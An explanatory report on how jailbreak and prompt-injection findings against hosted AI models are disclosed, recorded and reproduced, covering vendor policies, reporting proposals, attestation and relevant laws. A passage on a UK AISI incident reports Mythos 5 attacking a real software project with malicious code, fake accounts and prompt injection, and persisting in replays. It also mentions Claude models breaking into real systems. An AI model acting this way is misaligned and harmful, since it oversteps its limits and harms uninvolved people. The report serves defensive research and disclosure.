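In 2022, the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database more than doubled to just over 400, and its editors proposed a way to group similar ones. They defined a "variant" as an incident that involves the same AI systems as a known incident, has the same causes and leads to similar harms. Editors could then collect many examples without investigating each one from the beginning.

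This definition is hard to apply to hosted models, because outsiders often cannot tell whether two incidents involved the same system. Suppose a jailbreak works in March and fails in April, and a reworded version works in May. If the provider had only filtered the March wording, the May attack exploits the same weakness and belongs under the first entry. If the provider had retrained the model to resist the attack and a later update weakened that training, the May attack has a new cause and arguably should have a new entry. An editor who sees only the two successful attacks cannot tell which happened.

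Filing a new, dated report that links to the old one is probably safer. Editors can merge the two later if the provider explains what it changed. If they merge them immediately, it may be hard to tell which results came before the fix.

### Who can close an entry?

The provider knows most about whether it has fixed a flaw, but it also has an interest in saying that it has. Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not have sole authority over whether to recognise a flaw, especially if nobody else can verify it. Under their proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, the provider first publishes a document stating its system's purpose and known limitations. A researcher who finds behaviour that contradicts this document submits the inputs and outputs. The provider checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the document. If it rejects the report, the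 researcher can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the provider would not show the researcher.

Once a report is accepted, the reporting system would keep the examples and repeat the test periodically, since a flaw that the provider fixes in one version may return in another. An entry would never be permanently closed but would show the date of the last successful retest, which is more informative than "fixed" for a changing model. The retests would miss new wordings, however, and Cattell and colleagues present them mainly as a tool for vendors, so outsiders would benefit only if the results were public.

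Another weakness of the proposal is that it lets providers exclude known problems that they do not intend, or are unable, to solve within a year. A provider could therefore declare all jailbreaks out of scope and leave the panel with nothing to decide. Cattell and colleagues would let the scope expand to include common uses that the provider had not planned for, but this does not clearly prevent a provider from excluding a known type of attack. Organisers tested the approach, with a panel to settle disputes, at the hacking conference DEF CON in 2024, and Longpre and colleagues think the trial showed it was feasible.

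### What happens when the model is retired?

None of the three entries in the table shows whether the models it names are still available, so an entry for a withdrawn model looks the same as one for a model still in use. Marking the entry "closed" after a withdrawal would be misleading, because the provider may never have fixed the flaw and the model's successor may share it. A separate "retired" status would show that nobody can repeat the test, without implying that the flaw is fixed.

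Publication delays make this a practical problem. 0DIN took more than a year to publish its case, longer than some models, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, stay in service. AVID labels its records from before 2025 "legacy" because its scope has changed, not because the models are no longer available.

### Why vendors keep jailbreaks out of security programmes

The registers depend on researchers having somewhere to report flaws and permission to publish them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Companies that provide models did better, with 48% mentioning AI vulnerabilities and only 8% having no channel.

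Policies that did mention AI treated different flaws very differently.

| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and a policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, for example, but the company had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues could not see the rules of private programmes. Their results therefore show what researchers can expect from public policies, which may differ from how companies handle reports.

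The vendors gave several reasons for excluding various kinds of AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable security impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited problems reproducing it, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch it. Google argued that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

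Google's first argument is convincing if security means protecting one customer from another. It is weaker for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, since the people at risk are not using the model. Jailbreaks are hard to fix, which is a good reason not to pay a bounty for every new wording. But a provider could still record them, and a record is arguably more necessary for a flaw that will last for years than for one that engineers can fix quickly. Providers could improve reproducibility themselves by keeping old configurations.

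### Proposals for a shared system

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, jailbreak researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies required researchers reporting jailbreaks that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. A public register could not list such a finding without the company's consent, even if its form had suitable fields.

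Anthropic was more open about jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone could report one affecting Claude Fable 5 without signing an agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. The programme shows that a provider can accept jailbreak reports without permanently barring people from publishing them.

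Elsewhere, researchers may get no useful reply. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products, but the two authors found no place in them to describe the method of attack. Both authors have a professional interest in better access for researchers, though their complaints are specific and the companies could answer them.

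They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. Companies would have a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occurred and how long each developer took to fix them. It would need its own rule for deciding when a flaw was fixed. Otherwise, companies could improve their figures by blocking one wording at a time.

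In 2025, 34 authors made a similar proposal. Its main parts, as Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise them in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, are legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, a coordination centre and a standard flaw report. The report would identify the system, give timestamps, explain how to reproduce the flaw and name any policies the flaw violated. For flaws in a model's output, it would also state how often relevant prompts produced the unwanted result. Timestamps are especially useful for hosted models, because a provider with good logs could use them to find the configuration that produced the response.

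FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues developed from this work, puts much of the proposal into practice. It is a free online form with six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a machine-readable report that the researcher can send to several developers and registers at once. The designers launched it as a demonstration in July 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. One recipient is CERT/CC, whose experts will review the reports and can issue vulnerability notes or CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

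FLARE-AI should save researchers from filling in a dozen forms, but it does not store reports or maintain a central list. If a researcher sends one report to five registers, they could create five entries with different numbers. The registers would still need a shared identifier for the finding, and someone would have to update every copy when the provider changed the model.

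## What would make a finding about a hosted model checkable later?

If a researcher saves the right evidence on the day of a discovery, others can check much of the finding years later without the provider's help. Repeating the test on the same system is harder because only the provider has the old weights and filters.

### A record that a researcher can make alone

The record below describes an invented finding about an invented model, orion-3. In it, a researcher built a small assistant on the model, hid instructions in a web page and found that the assistant sometimes followed them and disclosed a test file.

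| Item | What the researcher recorded |
|---|---|
| Model name | orion-3-2026-09-01, a snapshot, reached through the provider's own API |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12 to 11:40 UTC |
| Account and region | Standard paid account in Germany, EU processing |
| Settings | Default temperature (customers cannot change it), high reasoning effort, answers of up to 1,000 tokens |
| System prompt and tools | Full text, including the date in the prompt, and a saved copy of the web page |
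| Result | 88 disclosures in 400 attempts, or 22% (95% interval 18% to 26%) |
| Grading | A program searched each answer for a secret word from the test file, and the researcher read 50 answers to check it |
| Control prompts | The same page without the hidden instructions: no disclosures in 100 attempts |
| Change-detection baseline | Ten answers to each of 25 ordinary prompts and 25 borderline requests, collected both before and after the attack |
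| Reference model | The same attack on a downloadable model, identified by its hash: 140 disclosures in 400 attempts, or 35% |
| Evidence | All transcripts, the request numbers that the API returned, and a hash of the whole file |

The control prompts show that the hidden instructions caused the disclosures, since the assistant never disclosed the file without those instructions. The researcher collected the baseline twice to check for an update partway through, and included borderline requests to catch changes in filters.

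The researcher can publish the hash immediately and keep the transcripts private until the provider has had time to respond. When the transcripts come out, anyone can compute their hash and confirm that nobody has edited them since October.

This record still cannot prove that the model wrote the answers, because a dishonest researcher could have invented them before computing the hash. The provider could settle this by looking up the request numbers, if it has kept its logs and is willing to say what they contain. Otherwise, the best remedy is for a colleague to run the same test that day from another account. The record also doesn't show which weights and filters were in use, or whether customers elsewhere had the same configuration.

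How much this matters depends on the claim. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, consider closed models sufficient for an existence proof, which needs only one genuine example. "This assistant has disclosed a private file" is such a claim, and it stays true after any number of updates. They consider closed models sufficient for measuring or comparing behaviour only in principle, because those claims are supposed to hold for later runs too. The 22% in the record is a measurement, so it may hold only for that October morning. Recording the date at least helps readers see when not to expect the same behaviour.

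### What only the provider can supply

Michaelov and colleagues list three things a provider would have to offer: a way to request an exact version, continued access to old versions for a reasonable period, and some assurance that both promises are being kept. They knew of no provider that offered all three.

An exact version would have to cover more than the weights. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes safety problems it had largely addressed by updating the claude.ai system prompt, while it worked on training future models to avoid them. Someone using the same weights through the API with a different system prompt might still find these problems.

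A more useful label than OpenAI's system_fingerprint code would have separate parts for the weights, the provider's system prompt, the filters and the tools, and leave out which group of machines handled the request. If only the filter part had changed between October and February, a researcher whose replication failed would know to investigate the filters.

A public change log could serve much of the same purpose with fewer resources. Anthropic already keeps one for its documentation. Its system card (Anthropic, 2026) opens with dated corrections, including a repaired link and a change in the stated alignment risk from "low" to "very low". One entry attributes certain concerns to the prior version of the model's safeguards, which shows readers that the safeguards have changed. A similar log for the service itself would give the date of each change, the layer and the models affected.

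Advance notice of a model's retirement is useful mainly because it lets researchers measure the model one last time. With a few months' notice, a researcher can run an attack several hundred times on the old model and its successor on the same day. After the shutdown, researchers can still compare the attack's success rate on the successor with its recorded rate on the old model. Meteorologists do something similar when they replace a thermometer, running the old and new ones side by side for a while so that they can connect the two series of readings.

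### Keeping the weights and giving access to them

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. This is valuable because a finding about a model could never be checked once its weights were deleted. The promise does not cover letting outsiders run the models. Anthropic wrote only that it would be able to make them available again and was exploring ways to do so for selected models.

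Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it on claude.ai for all paying users and offered it on the API by request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company intended to grant requests liberally. It chose Opus 3 partly for its character and its popularity with users, and made no commitment to do the same for other models. For security research, the most useful models to keep are those with important unresolved findings, whether or not they are popular.

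The commitment is also limited to the weights. To repeat the orion-3 test, a provider would also need the filters, system prompt and serving software from October. These are much smaller than the weights and cheap to store, but someone has to decide to keep them, and the old software may need work to run on new machines.

### Replaying an incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Investigators can learn much more when they have the transcripts and can still run the model, as a case from 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the capabilities of advanced models, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a real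 software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to mislead other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection.

To study this, AISI restarted the model from a point just before the malicious submission. The original evaluation had produced unauthorised actions in only 10 of 122 runs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so rerunning the whole test would have been inefficient.

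*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains how this worked. When a task exceeds the amount of text a model can handle, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The investigators produced such a summary from the saved transcript, added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the replies to the model's commands, so the model could not harm anyone.

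The investigators ran each of ten models 225 times, 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 of 25 is far too large to be chance.

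In July, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated, which suggested an honest mistake. If so, better information should have stopped the attacks. In the replay, it mostly did not, and Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm a real person. A transcript alone could not have shown this. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it continue its task.

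Anthropic ran its own replay of the same incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The figure is not directly comparable with AISI's, because AISI also counted preparations for an attack. But both organisations, using different methods, found that the July transcript was not a one-off.

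Providers can also use replays to correct their own accounts. In July, Anthropic described three other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems, as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe their targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, partly because it had rerun the models from several points in the transcripts with edited evidence. One model had originally stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, but it kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome had probably been luck.

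AISI's replay was not an exact reproduction, because before every experiment the investigators replaced wording such as "personas", the term used for real people in the model's own summary, with neutral descriptions. Some models also detected the simulation. GPT-6 Astra did so too often for AISI to trust its replay results, and in a separate set of 100 invented scenarios it stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. The investigators also could not find out which part of Mythos 5's training had produced the behaviour, because that would have required detailed information from Anthropic.

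Few researchers could have done even this much, because AISI had the models' full written reasoning and could switch off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks. A few people at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group got versions without sensitive details. Both organisations were also sharing material with METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic published Mythos 5's transcript from one of the other incidents, but only people with access to the restricted model could try to rerun it.

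Such access also depends on the provider's goodwill. eWeek reported that AISI, only weeks after disclosing the July incident, did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI was able to include the model in its later investigation. Researchers cannot plan a long-term study around access they may not get.

### Attestation, proofs and spot checks

If a provider does offer an old version, outsiders need some way to confirm that it is the right one. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation for cases where a provider might have a reason to conceal a change. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot easily tamper with. In simplified form, it works like this:

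1. When the service starts, the hardware computes hashes of the weights, the serving software and the settings it has loaded.
2. It creates a secret signing key inside the protected area, and issues a signed report that ties this key to those hashes.
3. The service signs each answer with the key.
4. The customer checks the signature on the answer, then checks that the report comes from genuine hardware and contains the expected hashes.

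The orion-3 researcher could then put the hashes in the record beside the model name. The signature would show that the researcher hadn't invented the answers, because only the protected area could have produced it. In February, a second team could tell from the new report whether it was attacking the same configuration, without seeing the weights or the filters.

Attestation covers only what the hardware has measured. A filter on a separate machine could change without affecting the report, so that machine would need its own report. A single hash of everything would change with every small software update and be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's code, which is a reason to publish a separate hash for each layer. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation does not protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. They name cost as its main limitation, since serving models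 this way on a commercial scale would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that does not yet exist for AI services.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a checker verify mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without seeing the secret numbers that went into it. A provider could prove that an answer came from weights with a particular hash without revealing the weights. However, these proofs take a long time to compute. In 2024, zkLLM, one of the systems that Ristea and Mavroudis cite, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, a run that normally takes seconds at most. Later methods may be faster, but leading models are also much larger. Proofs are therefore more practical for checking a few disputed answers than for checking the millions produced daily.

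Spot checks require less computation. A trusted party that holds the weights, such as an auditor, picks answers at random and recalculates them. *DiFR* does this by comparing the service's tokens with those that a trusted copy of the model produces from the same random seed. If a provider had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided that each check can recognise a substitute. That adds negligible computation for a service that handles millions of requests. The difficulty is finding an auditor whom the provider will trust with the weights, its most valuable files.

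These techniques can show that February's system differs from October's, but they can't restore a retired version. Repeating October's test still requires the provider to have kept that version and to let someone run it.

### Downloadable models as a fixed point

A team can run the reference model in the sample record without anybody's cooperation. Suppose the second team gets 4 disclosures in 400 attempts on orion-3 in February, instead of 88. They might have set up the attack wrongly, so they also run it on the downloadable model and get 34%, almost the same as the original 35%. Their method evidently works, so the most likely explanation is a change in the hosted service. If they got 1% on both models, they would suspect their own set-up first.

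Repeating work on downloadable models still takes effort. Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, repeated part of a study of AI models that look for vulnerabilities in code. The original study used two closed models and two downloadable ones, and they reran only the downloadable ones. With a Qwen model, they got the same main score as the original, 0.26, where guessing would give 0.25. With a DeepSeek model, the score fell from 0.30 to 0.22. They could see that this model had run out of memory on 21 of the 586 test cases, even on eight of the most powerful chips available to them, so they did not treat its result as representative. The best score in the original study, 0.32, came from the closed model GPT-4o, and they did not try to confirm it.

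Michaelov and colleagues warn that developers can update or withdraw downloadable models too, so they advise researchers to keep a copy of the files and record where and when they got them.

Testing a reference model gives little evidence of how vulnerable the hosted one is. Even between successive generations of Google's Gemma models, attacks rarely transferred. A downloadable reference model also runs without the provider's filters, which may be what stops an attack on the hosted service. Researchers can use the reference model to show that a technique works in principle and that they applied it correctly, but they still have to measure the hosted model's vulnerability directly.

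### Cost, old flaws and exposed defences

Providers have good reason not to offer every old version to every customer all year. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number, and that it must retire old models to make room for new ones. But researchers need only occasional access to check a finding. If a provider loaded an old configuration for two days every quarter and let approved researchers book time on it, the model would run for about 2% of the year. Engineers would still have to keep the old software working, so a sensible scheme might cover only versions named in serious reports.

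Keeping a flawed model reachable could also help attackers. An old version may comply with requests that its successor refuses, and once an attack is published, anyone can try it. Approved accounts, logging and usage limits would reduce this risk but not remove it. If a model gives real help with weapons or cyberattacks, researchers may have to access it on the provider's premises or through a body such as AISI. Most reported flaws are much less dangerous, so the restrictions for them could be lighter.

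The hardest objection is that access to old filters would help attackers. Somebody with unlimited access to last month's filter can practise on it until an attack gets through, then try the same attack on this month's. It will often work if the provider has changed little. Delaying access to old filters would help, as would capping the number of attempts. Labels, hashes and a dated log don't raise this problem, because they give an attacker nothing to practise on.

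### Which changes must providers disclose by law?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough. Thoroughly retraining a model under its old name would probably qualify, but adding a filter or rewriting the system prompt probably would not, since neither modifies the model in the usual sense. Either change could still determine whether a jailbreak works. Ristea and Mavroudis make the law sound broader than it is when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify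 any substantial modification to an AI system.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A change to the service does not by itself trigger this duty. Some categories of incident count only if they cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so a jailbreak found in a researcher's test would rarely qualify. Outsiders may never see the reports that developers do file, because they are exempt from California's public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes.

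New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York shortens the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents to 72 hours, but this does not help a researcher explain a failed replication. Illinois may be more useful because it will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could ask for a dated list of filter and prompt changes, if the developer has kept one.

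The EU AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 come under separate rules. Their providers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the authorities on request, and must report serious incidents if the model poses systemic risk.

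The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to covering silent updates. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think a change has materially undermined their case for accepting a model's risks. Removing a filter the case relied on could meet that test. Adding a filter to block a reported jailbreak is the kind of change most likely to make a replication fail, but it would normally strengthen the case, so the company would have no reason to update the report. The full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.
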